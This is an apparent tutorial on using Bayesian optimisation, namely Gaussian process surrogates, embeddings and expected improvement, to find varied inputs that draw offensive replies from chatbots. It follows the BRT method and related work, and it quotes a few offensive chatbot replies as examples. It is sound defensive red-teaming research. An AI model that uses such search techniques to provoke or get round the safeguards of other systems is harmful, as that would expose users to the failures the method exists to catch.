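# Bayesian optimisation for finding diverse failure cases in language models

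## The search problem and the testing loop

Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing which experiments to run when each one is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses that model to predict the results of the remaining experiments, and picks the next ones accordingly. One recent application is red teaming, which means looking for inputs that make an AI system misbehave before its users come across them. Each experiment here consists of sending one message to a language model and scoring the reply. The aim is to find many failures that differ from one another.

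Bayesian optimisation is useful when there are far more candidate messages than testers can try. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) worked with collections of up to one million user messages and a budget of 20,000 calls to the model under test, enough to try 2 per cent of the largest collection. Calls cost money when a company charges by the query, and a large model takes appreciable computing time to answer. Choosing messages at random wastes nearly all of the calls, because only 0.8 per cent of random picks from the largest collection drew an offensive reply, or about 160 failures per 20,000 calls.

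The best-known earlier approach comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Perez, Huang and colleagues had one language model write 500,000 questions, sent all of them to a chatbot built on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and ran a classifier over the replies. The classifier marked 18,444 replies, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive. The replies did not influence which questions were sent next. Lee and colleagues describe such testing as "brute-force", which fits this first stage well but is less fair to the later stages, in which Perez and colleagues used the results to produce harder questions. They showed the question-writing model questions that had drawn offensive replies, fine-tuned it on such questions, and finally trained it by reinforcement learning with offensiveness as the reward. These steps all came after the first 500,000 calls, so they did not reduce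 that number.

The reinforcement learning also exposed a second difficulty, which was that the search kept finding similar failures. In its most aggressive setting, the trained model drew offensive replies more than 40 per cent of the time, over ten times the original rate, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible" and were variations on asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. A developer trying to repair the chatbot would learn much less from these failures than their number suggests.

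### Terms and the formal problem

The *target model* is the language model under test, and a *test input* is a user message sent to it. A *scorer*, either a classifier or another language model acting as judge, gives each test input and its answer a number called the *failure score*. For Lee and colleagues, this score runs from -1 to 1, and any test input that scores above 0 is a *failure case*. Their scorer for chatbots was a classifier trained on Bot Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a set of conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. It read the user's message and the reply joined together. They also tested an image generator, using a safety filter as the scorer. The filter's raw values ran from -1.22 to 0.82, so they divided the negative values by 1.22 and the positive ones by 0.82 to make the scores run from -1 to 1 while keeping the boundary at 0.

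*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a *failure mode* as a recurring pattern of failure cases that share an error mechanism or underlying cause. Its failure cases are wrong answers to questions with a checkable solution, whereas Lee and colleagues looked for offensive replies, but the distinction between failure cases and failure modes applies to both. For example, a hundred failure cases that all come from questions about being invisible may well belong to a single failure mode.

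The *candidate pool* is the fixed collection of untested user inputs from which the search chooses. The *query budget* is the maximum number of test inputs the search may send to the target model, and the *hit rate* is the share of those inputs that turn out to be failure cases. Lee and colleagues treat the target model and the scorer as black boxes, so the search uses only the answers and scores they produce.

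Write $T$ for the set of test inputs sent, $T^{+}$ for the failure cases among them, and $N$ for the query budget. The problem, as Lee and colleagues state it, is

$$\text{maximise } |T^{+}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |T| = N, \quad \text{Self-BLEU}^{(k)}(T^{+}) < D.$$

Since $N$ is fixed, maximising the number of failure cases also maximises the hit rate. Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a set overlap in wording, with lower values for more varied sets. The superscript denotes an average over random subsets of $k$ failure cases (100 in the experiments), which allows a set of 200 failures to be compared with a set of 8,000. $D$ is the limit on overlap. In the dialogue experiments, Lee and colleagues set it 0.1 points below the overlap of the rival methods, so the constraint requires slightly more variety than those methods achieved. This standard is relative, so it is lenient if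 the rival methods' failures were repetitive.

This formula doesn't account for failure modes, so two failure cases with the same cause satisfy the constraint if they have no words in common. Huang and colleagues write an objective that counts modes. If the search has found $n_k$ failure cases of mode $k$, the total value is the sum of $\min(n_k, m)$ over all modes, where $m$ is a cap. With a cap of 5, a hundred failure cases score 5 if they all share one mode and 100 if they are spread evenly over twenty. This objective is closer to what a developer wants, but nobody knows the modes until the failures have been found and sorted. Huang and colleagues concede that it is hard to optimise directly, and they use it to guide the design of their search. Word overlap is a cruder substitute, but a program can compute it at every step.

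### Where the candidate pool comes from

There are far too many possible user messages to rank them all, so the search needs a much smaller pool of candidates that is still much larger than the query budget. Lee and colleagues built theirs from existing datasets and from text that language models wrote for the purpose.

| Candidate pool | Inputs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom zero-shot | 1,000,000 | questions written by the language model Bloom |
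| OPT-66B zero-shot | 500,000 | questions written by the language model OPT-66B |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | utterances from a dialogue dataset |
| DailyDialog | 72,000 | utterances from a dialogue dataset |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | utterances from a dialogue dataset |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | utterances from conversations meant to provoke a chatbot |
| Real Toxicity Prompts | 100,000 | openings of texts for GPT-3 to continue |
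| OPT-66B image prompts | 79,000 | image descriptions written by OPT-66B |

For the dialogue pools, they took the utterances in each dataset's training set and removed duplicates. For the question pools, they used a prompt from Perez and colleagues, "List of questions to ask someone: 1.", and had the model complete it repeatedly until they had enough distinct questions. This prompt was "zero-shot", meaning it contained no example questions. The image prompts came from nine variants of a similar request, which combined three openings ("Image of", "Photo of", "Picture of") with three kinds of subject. Real Toxicity Prompts already contains GPT-3's continuations and their toxicity ratings, so each "query" in that experiment looked up a recorded answer.

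The choice of pool limits the hit rate a search can reach. Random picks from ConvAI2 failed 1.1 per cent of the time, which implies roughly 1,300 failure cases among its 116,000 utterances. A search that made 20,000 queries there and found every failure case would have a hit rate of about 6 per cent. In the Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool, where a quarter of random picks failed, the corresponding maximum is close to 80 per cent. Hit rates from different pools are therefore not directly comparable. The pool also limits the kinds of failure a search can find. For example, opening questions will not reveal a fault that appears only after twenty exchanges.

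### One pass through the loop

Lee and colleagues named their method Bayesian red teaming, or BRT. The plain version, BRT(s), only selects inputs from the pool. It first draws 50 inputs at random, sends them to the target model and scores the answers. It then fits a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that predicts an input's failure score from its *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, with similar texts lying close together. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives each untested input a predicted score and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.

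The program then ranks the inputs with an acquisition function, which combines prediction and uncertainty into a priority for testing and subtracts a penalty for wording shared with the failure cases already found. From the top 200 inputs, the program selects a batch of ten that are unlike one another, sends them, scores the replies, and adds the results to the record. It increases the weight of the penalty if the failure cases so far overlap more than the limit allows, and reduces the weight if there is room to spare. Then it fits the surrogate again and repeats the cycle. A budget of 20,000 allows 1,995 rounds after the initial sample.

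Suppose the random sample includes a question about being invisible, which scores 0.4, and one about favourite foods, which scores -0.9. The surrogate then predicts higher scores for questions whose embeddings are near the first, and some of them enter the next batch. If several succeed, the predictions for that region rise further, but the deduction for questions that repeat their words also grows. Eventually a question about revenge or money, with a lower prediction but new wording, ranks above the thirtieth question about invisibility.

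At a base rate of 0.8 per cent, an initial random sample of 50 from the Bloom pool has about a two in three chance of containing no failure cases. The search can still proceed because the scores are graded. An answer scoring -0.2 is harmless by the definition above, but it came closer to failing than one scoring -0.9, and the surrogate can learn from that difference. If the scorer returned only pass or fail, fifty passes would give the surrogate no basis for distinguishing one part of the pool from another.

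Ranking the pool saves queries because it requires no calls to the target model. It does take computing time, and a full run of BRT(s) on the ConvAI2 pool took three hours on a machine with one graphics processor. That time is worth spending when the target model is large or its provider charges per query, but not when the tester could run the whole pool through a small model in an afternoon.

### One best point or many failures

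Textbook Bayesian optimisation has a different goal, which Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes as finding the input that maximises an unknown function. The loop is much like the one above, and at the end the program returns a single solution, such as the best point it has evaluated. Frazier uses "expensive" to mean that the number of evaluations is limited, typically to a few hundred, because each takes hours, costs money or relies on a human subject with limited patience. Most successful applications have inputs of 20 dimensions or fewer. Red teaming uses thousands of evaluations, and sentence embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. The finite pool makes up for some of this, since a program can score every candidate instead of searching a continuous space.

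The larger change is in what counts as success. A search for the single worst reply would keep testing inputs near one that scored 0.9 to try to reach 0.95. Under the formal problem above, every input that scores above the threshold counts as one failure case, so inputs scoring 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95 count equally.

This makes the task resemble *active search*, which Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, define as finding as many members of a valuable class as possible, such as fraudulent transactions or promising drug compounds, with a fixed number of queries. The value of a search is the number of targets found. They show that always testing the likeliest candidate can be a mistake, because clusters are worth investigating even at somewhat worse odds. For example, two linked inputs might either both fail or both pass, with a 0.3 chance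 of failing, while a third, unrelated input has a 0.4 chance of failing. A tester with two queries who starts with the third input expects 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 failures. Starting with one of the linked inputs raises this to 0.88, because if it fails, the other is certain to fail too, and if it passes, the tester can use the remaining query on the third input.

A plain count of failures also favours searches that stay in a cluster once they have found one. Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, give the example of drug screening, where procedures tuned for hit rate tend to propose compounds of very similar structure that prove less useful later. They divide the targets into classes and make each further find in a class add less to the score. Their default score for a class is the logarithm of one plus the number found,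 so the first member adds 0.69 and the hundredth adds 0.01. A near-duplicate failure case still adds some value, which seems right because a second example helps to confirm that the first was not a fluke.

Nguyen and Garnett also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best achievable value in the worst case. The proof depends on contrived instances in which only a hidden set of points encodes the location of a large group of targets. Language is probably easier to search, since similar messages often receive similar replies. BRT's objective also differs from theirs because it penalises shared words and has no classes. Still, the result is a reason to expect no general guarantee for methods of this type and to judge them by experiment.

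### From expensive experiments to red teaming

Frazier traces Bayesian optimisation to work by Harold Kushner in 1964 and by Antanas Žilinskas and Jonas Močkus in the 1970s. It attracted much more attention after Donald Jones and colleagues published their Efficient Global Optimization algorithm in 1998, and engineers used it widely for design problems in which each trial required a long simulation. In 2012 Jasper Snoek and colleagues showed that it was useful for training deep neural networks, where each evaluation is a full training run, and many machine learning researchers began using it.

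Between 2019 and 2021, several groups used Bayesian optimisation to find small changes that made image and graph classifiers err. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to classifiers of text and protein sequences. Its attack starts from a sentence that the classifier labels correctly and swaps words for near-synonyms until the label changes. It maximises the score of the strongest wrong label minus the score of the right one, and succeeds when this difference reaches 0. Earlier attacks ranked the words once by importance and replaced them in that order, which limits the search to a small fraction of the possible sentences. For a ten-word sentence with five options per word, counting the original, such a greedy attack can consider 41 versions out of nearly ten million.

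Deokjae Lee and Hyun Oh Song of Seoul National University worked on both this attack and BRT, which reuses two of the attack's efficiency measures by fitting the surrogate to a well-spread subset of past results and testing inputs in varied batches. The 2022 surrogate treated two texts as similar when they had the same words in the same positions. That makes sense for edits of one sentence but very little sense for a pool of unrelated messages, so BRT compares embeddings instead. The earlier attack could also stop searching after one success and then reduce the number of altered words, whereas BRT has to continue searching and keep its successes different from one another.

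Lee and colleagues presented BRT at the 2023 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Besides BRT(s), they introduced BRT(e), which also edits the inputs it selects, and a variant of each, marked "+r", that gives the surrogate a score of the input itself. Their target models included the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, two chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. Newer systems have long since overtaken these models, but researchers still work on the same problem. *PROBELLM* (2026) also spends a fixed budget adaptively to find varied failures, though it uses a tree search instead of a Gaussian process and writes new test inputs during the search.

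## Predicting failure scores with a Gaussian process

BRT's surrogate, a Gaussian process, predicts the failure score of an untested message by comparing the message with those already tested. The variance of the prediction is smaller when the search has already tested similar messages.

### From text to correlation

Lee and colleagues turned messages into embeddings with all-distilroberta-v1, a small pretrained language model that outputs 768 numbers for any text. Its developers trained it to place texts with related meanings close together, without using failure scores. BRT does not train it further, so the program can embed the whole pool once, before the first query.

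The kernel then converts the distance between two embeddings into a correlation between their scores. Write $c_i(u)$ for the $i$-th number in the embedding of message $u$, and $d$ for the number of dimensions. The scaled distance $r$ between two messages is given by

$$r^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\left(c_i(u)-c_i(u')\right)^2}{\ell_i^2},$$

and the Matérn kernel, in the form most common in Bayesian optimisation, is

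$$\kappa(u,u') = \sigma_f^2\left(1+\sqrt{5}\,r+\tfrac{5}{3}r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r}.$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ measures how widely scores vary around their average. When it equals 1, $\kappa$ is the correlation between the two scores. This correlation is 1 for identical embeddings and falls to 0.90 at $r = 0.37$, 0.52 at $r = 1$, 0.20 at $r = 1.75$ and 0.03 at $r = 3$.

Each dimension has its own length scale $\ell_i$. A short length scale means that a small difference in that dimension makes the two scores nearly unrelated, and a very long one means that the dimension hardly matters. The program searches for length scales that explain the observed scores well and are plausible under a prior distribution. Lee and colleagues ran 20 steps of gradient-based fitting in each round, starting from the previous round's values. With 768 length scales and at most 1,000 results, the prior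 considerably influences the fitted values.

### Prediction and uncertainty

Suppose the search has tested $n$ inputs. Put their scores in a vector $\mathbf{y}$, the kernel values between every pair of them in a matrix $\mathbf{K}$, and the kernel values between them and an untested input $u$ in a vector $\boldsymbol{\kappa}_u$. The predicted score and its variance are

$$\mu(u) = \mu_0 + \boldsymbol{\kappa}_u^{\top}\left(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\left(\mathbf{y}-\mu_0\mathbf{1}\right),$$

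$$s^2(u) = \kappa(u,u) - \boldsymbol{\kappa}_u^{\top}\left(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\boldsymbol{\kappa}_u.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior mean, the prediction for an input unlike anything tested so far. The difference $\mathbf{y}-\mu_0\mathbf{1}$ is how far each result lay above or below $\mu_0$. The vector $\boldsymbol{\kappa}_u$ gives more weight to tested inputs that resemble $u$, and the inverse matrix corrects for overlap among the tested inputs, so that ten near-copies of one question don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. The noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ is zero if the same input always receives the same score. In the second formula, the first term is the uncertainty before any testing and the second is the amount testing has removed.

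In this example, the Gaussian process has a prior mean of 0, a signal variance of 1 and no noise, and one question about being invisible has scored 0.8. A candidate question about being invisible for a day has a correlation of 0.9 with it, so its predicted score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, with a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A question about favourite foods, with a correlation of 0.2, has a predicted score of 0.16 and a variance of 0.96, both close to the prior values. The predictions are normal distributions, so the first candidate has a 95 per cent chance of scoring above 0 and the second has a 56 per cent chance.

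The second figure is too high for most pools, because a prior mean of 0 implies that half of all inputs fail. When failures are rare, the fitted mean will be well below zero. With a prior mean of −0.6, the score of 0.8 is 1.4 above the mean, and the predictions become −0.6 + 0.9 × 1.4 = 0.66 for the invisibility question and −0.32 for the food question.

Adding a second tested question shows the effect of the inverse matrix. Suppose the prior mean is 0 again and the second question also has a correlation of 0.9 with the first candidate. If the two tested questions have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the candidate's variance falls only from 0.19 to 0.15. If their correlation is 0.65, it falls to 0.02, because they resemble the candidate in different ways and together leave little uncertainty about its score.

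The variance formula does not use the scores. In the example with one tested question, the candidate's variance would still be 0.19 if that question had scored −0.8. A low variance therefore means that the search has tested nearby inputs, but their scores may still contradict one another. A Gaussian prediction also extends beyond the limits of the scale. About a quarter of the first candidate's predicted distribution lies above 1, the maximum score.

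### Sampled answers and graded scores

Lee and colleagues write these formulas without the noise term. That suits three of their five chatbots, which always chose the most probable next word and so gave the same reply to the same message. For the other two, based on GPT-3.5, they followed OpenAI's settings. Chatbots more often sample their replies, so the same message might score −0.3 on one call and 0.4 on the next.

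When replies are sampled, the surrogate has to predict an input's average score from the scores of single replies. *BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian optimisation to adjust a language model's internal activations so that it produces high-scoring outputs. The paper proves that the score of one sampled output is an unbiased observation of the average score, with noise whose size depends on the range of the scale. The same reasoning applies to a test input and its sampled reply. On a scale from −1 to 1, the noise variance cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when the scores split evenly between the two extremes.

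With a noise variance of 0.25, the score of 0.8 in the example may be partly luck. The first candidate's predicted score falls from 0.72 to 0.72 / 1.25 = 0.576, and its variance rises from 0.19 to 1 − 0.81 / 1.25 = 0.352. Averaging four replies to the tested question would reduce the variance to 0.24 but take three more calls. BRT sends each input once and uses those calls to test new inputs. This seems sensible when the aim is to find many failures, although if the model samples its replies, some of the recorded failure cases would pass on a second attempt.

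Part of the advantage of graded scores over pass-or-fail verdicts also comes from lower noise. Suppose an input draws two kinds of reply equally often, one scoring −0.1 and the other 0.1. These graded scores have a variance of 0.01. If the scorer recorded only −1 for a pass and 1 for a failure, the results for the same replies would have a variance of 1. A candidate correlated 0.9 with this input has a variance of 0.20 after one graded result and 0.60 after one pass-or-fail result.

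Graded scores also distinguish between passes. With a prior mean of −0.6, a candidate correlated 0.9 with an input that scored −0.2 gets a prediction of −0.24, whereas the same correlation with an input that scored −0.9 gives −0.87. All this assumes that the scores reflect how bad a reply is. A classifier's score may measure its confidence that a reply is offensive, which is only loosely related to how offensive the reply is.

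### Fitting on a thousand results

The formulas require inverting an $n \times n$ matrix, which takes time proportional to $n^3$. Increasing $n$ from 1,000 results to 20,000 makes the inversion take 8,000 times as long, and BRT repeats it in every round. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted the surrogate on no more than 1,000 results at a time.

The program chooses these results so that their embeddings are far apart. It starts with one at random and compares every other result with those already chosen, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings). It adds the result whose closest match among those chosen is least similar to it, and repeats this until it has 1,000. Once the record holds more than 10,000 results, the program first draws 10,000 at random and chooses from those.

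Leaving out a near-copy of a tested input should do little damage, since it reduces the variance very little. However, the rule ignores scores. A search tests most densely where it finds failures, and a rule that favours distant points drops many of the results from those regions while keeping isolated messages from elsewhere. By the end of a full run, the surrogate uses one result in twenty. It can probably identify the broad regions of the pool that are risky fairly well, but is much worse at locating the boundary between failing and harmless messages within them.

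### Adding a score of the input

The "+r" variants of BRT extend each message's embedding with one number, the offensiveness score of the message on its own. For chatbots, this score comes from the same classifier that scores the message and reply together. Scoring the pool takes one classifier call per message, up to a million in total, but no calls to the target model. The score has its own length scale, so the fit can give it more weight than any of the other 768 numbers.

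Lee and colleagues measured how closely this input score tracks the failure score on four pools, with the chatbot BlenderBot-3B as the target model. The hit rates in the table are for 20,000 queries.

| Candidate pool | Correlation between input score and failure score | Hit rate of BRT(s) | Hit rate of BRT(s+r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom zero-shot | 0.24 | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| OPT-66B zero-shot | 0.46 | 11.4% | 52.5% |
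| Empathetic Dialogues | 0.35 | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| ConvAI2 | 0.41 | 4.3% | 4.8% |

A higher correlation doesn't always come with a larger gain. ConvAI2 has a much higher correlation than Bloom but a smaller gain, most likely because BRT(s) had already found about 860 of the roughly 1,300 failure cases in its pool, leaving few to find. The OPT-66B pool contains about 21,000 failure cases, judging by the random hit rate, so far more remained to be found.

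Much of the jump on the OPT-66B pool probably comes from the input score itself, since sending the 20,000 messages with the highest input scores, without a surrogate, gave a hit rate of 41.5 per cent. The low figure for BRT(s) on that pool also seems specific to BlenderBot-3B. Against another chatbot, GODEL-large, BRT(s) reached 40.8 per cent on the same pool, and using the input score raised this to 56.0 per cent.

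Some of the correlation arises because an offensive message can raise the joint score of message and reply even when the reply is harmless. The experiment on Real Toxicity Prompts avoids this by scoring only GPT-3's continuation. In that experiment, sending the openings with the highest toxicity scores did worse than choosing at random (24.0 per cent against 34.1), but giving the same scores to the surrogate raised its hit rate from 50.6 to 59.1 per cent. Ranking by input score assumes that a more toxic opening is always more likely to cause a failure. The surrogate learns the relationship from the results, so it can use the score even if the riskiest openings have mid-range scores.

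### When similar messages get different answers

The surrogate is useful only if messages with similar embeddings tend to receive similar failure scores. Agarwal and colleagues state a strict version of this assumption, that the difference between two texts' scores is at most a constant times the distance between their embeddings. This holds automatically in their word-guessing task, because the score is itself a similarity between embeddings, but it remains an assumption in their experiments on molecules.

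There are clear exceptions for chatbots. Lee and colleagues list messages whose replies changed after their editing method replaced up to three words. When BlenderBot-3B was asked what it would bring to a desert island, it answered that it would bring a lot of food and water. With "grab" in place of "bring", it answered that it would grab a gun and go to the nearest town. In another pair, the chatbot called a group great when asked for first impressions, and a bunch of nerds after a slight rewording. The list doesn't include embedding distances, but an encoder trained on meaning is likely to place the two messages in each pair close together.

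We can't estimate from these examples how common such jumps are, because the program searched for edits that would raise the score. Averaged over a whole pool, the assumption seems to hold reasonably well. On the Bloom pool, BRT(s) had a hit rate of 10.3 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for random choice. The two rates should have been about the same if embeddings carried no information about failure.

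The way a model chooses words is one likely cause of the exceptions. If it always takes the most probable next word, a tiny change in the probabilities can alter one word and everything after it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the score then changes in steps as they vary their adjustment to the model, whereas the average score over sampled outputs changes continuously. Sampling therefore makes the underlying function smoother, although individual results are noisier.

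The encoder can also cause poor predictions. It may give little weight to the feature that triggers a failure, such as a mocking tone, and a lot of weight to the topic. If two messages have nearly the same embedding but one scores 0.8 and the other −0.8, the Gaussian process can account for the difference only by shortening the length scales or raising the noise variance. Both changes apply across the whole pool, so they weaken predictions in regions where messages with similar embeddings do have similar scores.

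### Gaussian processes in hundreds of dimensions

BRT's surrogate works in 768 dimensions, far more than the 20 or so that Frazier gives as the usual limit for Bayesian optimisation. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) have since argued, in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, that the real obstacle is the length scales that standard software assumes rather than the number of dimensions.

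Their argument concerns problems in which every coordinate ranges from 0 to 1. The typical distance between two random points in such a space grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. If the length scales stay at 0.5, the kernel treats even 5,000 points in 24 dimensions as almost independent. Each result then provides almost no information about points outside its immediate surroundings, and the search tends to stay close to the best point found so far.

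The remedy is to let the length scales grow at the same rate as the distances. Hvarfner and colleagues use the prior

$$\ell_i \sim \text{LogNormal}\left(\sqrt{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\log d,\ \sqrt{3}\right)$$

and fix the signal variance at 1. With these changes, an otherwise standard Gaussian process came first on three of five practical tasks with between 124 and 6,392 dimensions, ahead of methods designed for high-dimensional problems. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains why fitting doesn't correct bad length scales by itself. If they start too short, the gradients that should lengthen them vanish. In an example with 1,000 dimensions, fitting to the data alone left the length scale at its starting value. A prior that favours long length scales counteracts this.

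The same remedy may not suit text. Many sentence encoders, including all-distilroberta-v1, scale every embedding to length 1, so the distance between two messages is at most 2. With length scales of 0.5, the Matérn kernel gives two typical random points in a 768-dimensional cube a correlation of almost zero. It gives two messages a correlation of 0.14 if their cosine similarity is 0.5, and 0.59 if it is 0.9. The problem that Hvarfner and colleagues describe is therefore much milder here.

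Their prior could even do harm if a tester applied it to such embeddings without rescaling. Its most probable length scale at 768 dimensions is about 5.7, which would give two messages with a cosine similarity of 0 a correlation of 0.95, so the surrogate would start out treating almost all messages in the pool as close neighbours.

Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, simplified the surrogate further by replacing the usual kernel with a linear one, which makes it a form of Bayesian linear regression. An ordinary linear kernel performs badly because its predictions and variances keep growing towards the edge of the space, so the search keeps choosing points there. They avoided this by mapping the inputs onto a sphere, where the kernel depends only on cosine similarity. Their method matched the best existing methods on tasks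 with 60 to 6,392 dimensions, and more flexible polynomial kernels added almost nothing.

Their experiments closest to red teaming used molecules represented by 256-number embeddings, and the linear kernel clearly beat the method of Hvarfner and colleagues on them. Text embeddings of length 1 already lie on a sphere, so a tester could try this kernel with little effort. The number of operations needed to fit it grows with $nd^2$ instead of $n^3$. Fitting it to all 20,000 results of a BRT run would take roughly twelve times as many operations as fitting the Matérn kernel to 1,000. It is still an open question whether failure scores are close enough to linear in the embedding for this kernel to predict them well.

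They also found that a standard kernel generally predicted better than the linear ones on randomly chosen points. On points chosen by a search, the standard kernel and the linear kernels with and without the sphere all predicted about equally well, even though the linear kernel without the sphere failed badly when used to guide a search. A tester who compares surrogates by their accuracy on a random sample of messages could therefore pick the wrong one.

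### Other surrogates

A tester can also shorten the embeddings before fitting the Gaussian process. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) did this with 512-number embeddings of mathematical skills. Principal component analysis, a common technique, keeps the directions in which the texts vary most, but these may not be the directions that separate failures from passes. If a pool of questions varies mostly by topic while the failures depend on tone, the shortened embeddings would lose the information that helps predict failures.

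Neural networks are another option. A Bayesian neural network treats its weights as uncertain, so it produces a variance with each prediction. A prior-fitted network trains in advance on many artificial datasets and then makes predictions for a new one directly. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) found that several studies favouring such models had compared them with weak, outdated or incorrectly implemented Gaussian processes. They re-ran six methods on six tasks, with 20 runs of each and budgets of up to 1,000 evaluations. The Gaussian process of Hvarfner and colleagues did at least as well as a Bayesian neural network, and sometimes considerably better.

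They conclude that there is no compelling evidence for more complex surrogates on continuous high-dimensional problems. This conclusion applies only partly to choosing from a fixed pool of texts, which is a different kind of problem. A small network could still be attractive for red teaming if its variances prove reliable, because it can train on every result without computation time growing cubically.

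Language models can serve as surrogates too. A tester would show the model some past inputs with their scores and ask it to predict the score of a new one. Because the model would read the input's text directly, it might notice the difference between "bring" and "grab" that an embedding blurs. Lei and Cooper (2026) studied such predictions in *Elicitation Matters*, showing the model only a few points from simple numerical functions like straight lines and bell curves. Telling the model the correct type of function improved its predictions, and naming the wrong type made them worse. The predictions also changed depending on whether the model made them separately or in one list.

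The models' uncertainty estimates were a bigger problem. Under a neutral prompt, they often had little or no relation to how much the data left undetermined, and sometimes the relation was reversed. Warning the model that many functions fitted the data improved the estimates when it predicted each point separately. The order of the evidence also mattered, whereas a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel gives the same predictions whatever the order. Lei and Cooper report that these differences changed which points a search selected. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o, answered without step-by-step reasoning, and newer ones may do better.

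The number of language model calls is a further obstacle for large pools. Predicting scores for a million messages one at a time would take a million calls in every round, which is fifty times BRT's whole query budget for the target model. A Gaussian process could first narrow the pool to the 200 candidates that BRT already shortlists in each round, but a full run would still take about 400,000 calls.

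## Choosing which inputs to test next

For each untested message in the pool, the Gaussian process gives a predicted score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. An acquisition function combines these two numbers into a single priority. The priorities determine how the search divides its queries between messages that are almost certain to fail in a way already found and messages that will probably pass but lie in an untested part of the pool.

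### Expected improvement

BRT uses expected improvement, which measures how far a message is likely to exceed a reference value $\tau$. A message that scores above $\tau$ improves on it by the difference. One that scores below $\tau$ has an improvement of zero, however low its score. As Lee and colleagues define it, expected improvement is the average of this quantity under the surrogate's prediction:

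$$\text{EI}(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(f(u)-\tau,\,0\right)\right],$$

where $f(u)$ is the failure score of message $u$. The prediction is a normal distribution, so we can write the score as $\mu + s\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal variable. With $z = (\mu-\tau)/s$, the improvement is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ exceeds $-z$. Averaging over those values gives the closed form

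$$\text{EI}(u) = \int_{-z}^{\infty}\left(\mu-\tau+s\varepsilon\right)\varphi(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = (\mu-\tau)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z).$$

Here $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the area under the curve to the left of $z$, which equals the probability that the message beats the reference. The program can evaluate this formula for a million messages almost instantly.

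The first term is the predicted margin over the reference, multiplied by the probability of beating it. The second term increases with uncertainty. When the predicted score equals the reference, the first term is zero and expected improvement is about $0.4s$. Expected improvement always rises with the predicted score, at a rate of $\Phi(z)$, and with the standard deviation, at a rate of $\varphi(z)$. Uncertainty helps because every score below the reference counts as zero improvement, however low it is. A message that could score anywhere from −0.9 to 0.9 therefore gains from its possible high scores without being penalised for how low it might score.

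### The reference value

Textbook expected improvement is measured against the best score so far, which suits a search for a single maximum but works badly in a search for many failures. Suppose the best score so far is 0.5 and there are three candidates. A has a predicted score of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, B has 0.1 with 0.5, and C has −0.2 with 0.9. Their expected improvements are 0.008, 0.060 and 0.112, so the search tests C. Yet A has a better than 99.99 per cent chance of being a failure case, compared with 41 per cent for C. A ranks last because it is unlikely to score higher than a failure the search has already found.

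The problem gets worse as the search finds higher scores. When the best score so far is 0.9, A's expected improvement is below 10⁻⁸, while C's is still 0.048. Once a reply has scored the maximum of 1, no message can improve on it. The ranking then depends only on the part of each predicted distribution that lies above 1, even though no real score can exceed 1.

With a reference of 0, the values become 0.400 for A, 0.253 for B and 0.268 for C, so A wins. Lee and colleagues obtain this reference by capping every past score at 0 before taking the maximum. Leaving the diversity penalty aside, their reference is

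$$\tau = \max_{i}\ \min\left(f(t_i),\,0\right),$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th test input sent. Until the search finds its first failure case, this equals the best score so far, and from then on it stays at 0.

The full reference also includes the diversity penalty, but the paper is inconsistent about its sign. The main text subtracts the penalty from each capped score, whereas both printed algorithms add it. Subtraction matches the objective, which deducts the same kind of penalty from every candidate. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 for the reference input and for all three candidates. If the program subtracts it in both places, the penalties cancel and the program still chooses A. If it adds the penalty to the reference, the reference is 0.6 higher than it would be with subtraction. The expected improvement then falls to 0.001 for A and 0.092 for C, so the program chooses C and the original problem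 returns. The plus sign is therefore probably a misprint, and the main text's version is the one to follow.

Even with a reference of 0, expected improvement doesn't quite match the goal of counting failures. C ranks slightly above B because it could fail by a wider margin, although B is more likely to fail (58 per cent, against 41 per cent for C). Some of C's margin comes from predicted scores above 1, which are impossible. If the program treated those scores as exactly 1, expected improvement would drop to 0.230 for C and 0.246 for B, and B would rank higher.

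The preference for high scores can still be useful, because automatic scorers make mistakes and a reply that scores 0.02 seems more likely to be a false alarm than one that scores 0.8. Lee and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for a failure to reduce false alarms. Expected improvement already favours higher scores, and it does so without discarding the borderline cases.

### Other rules for the same candidates

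Several other acquisition functions use the same two numbers. The table applies them to A, B and C.

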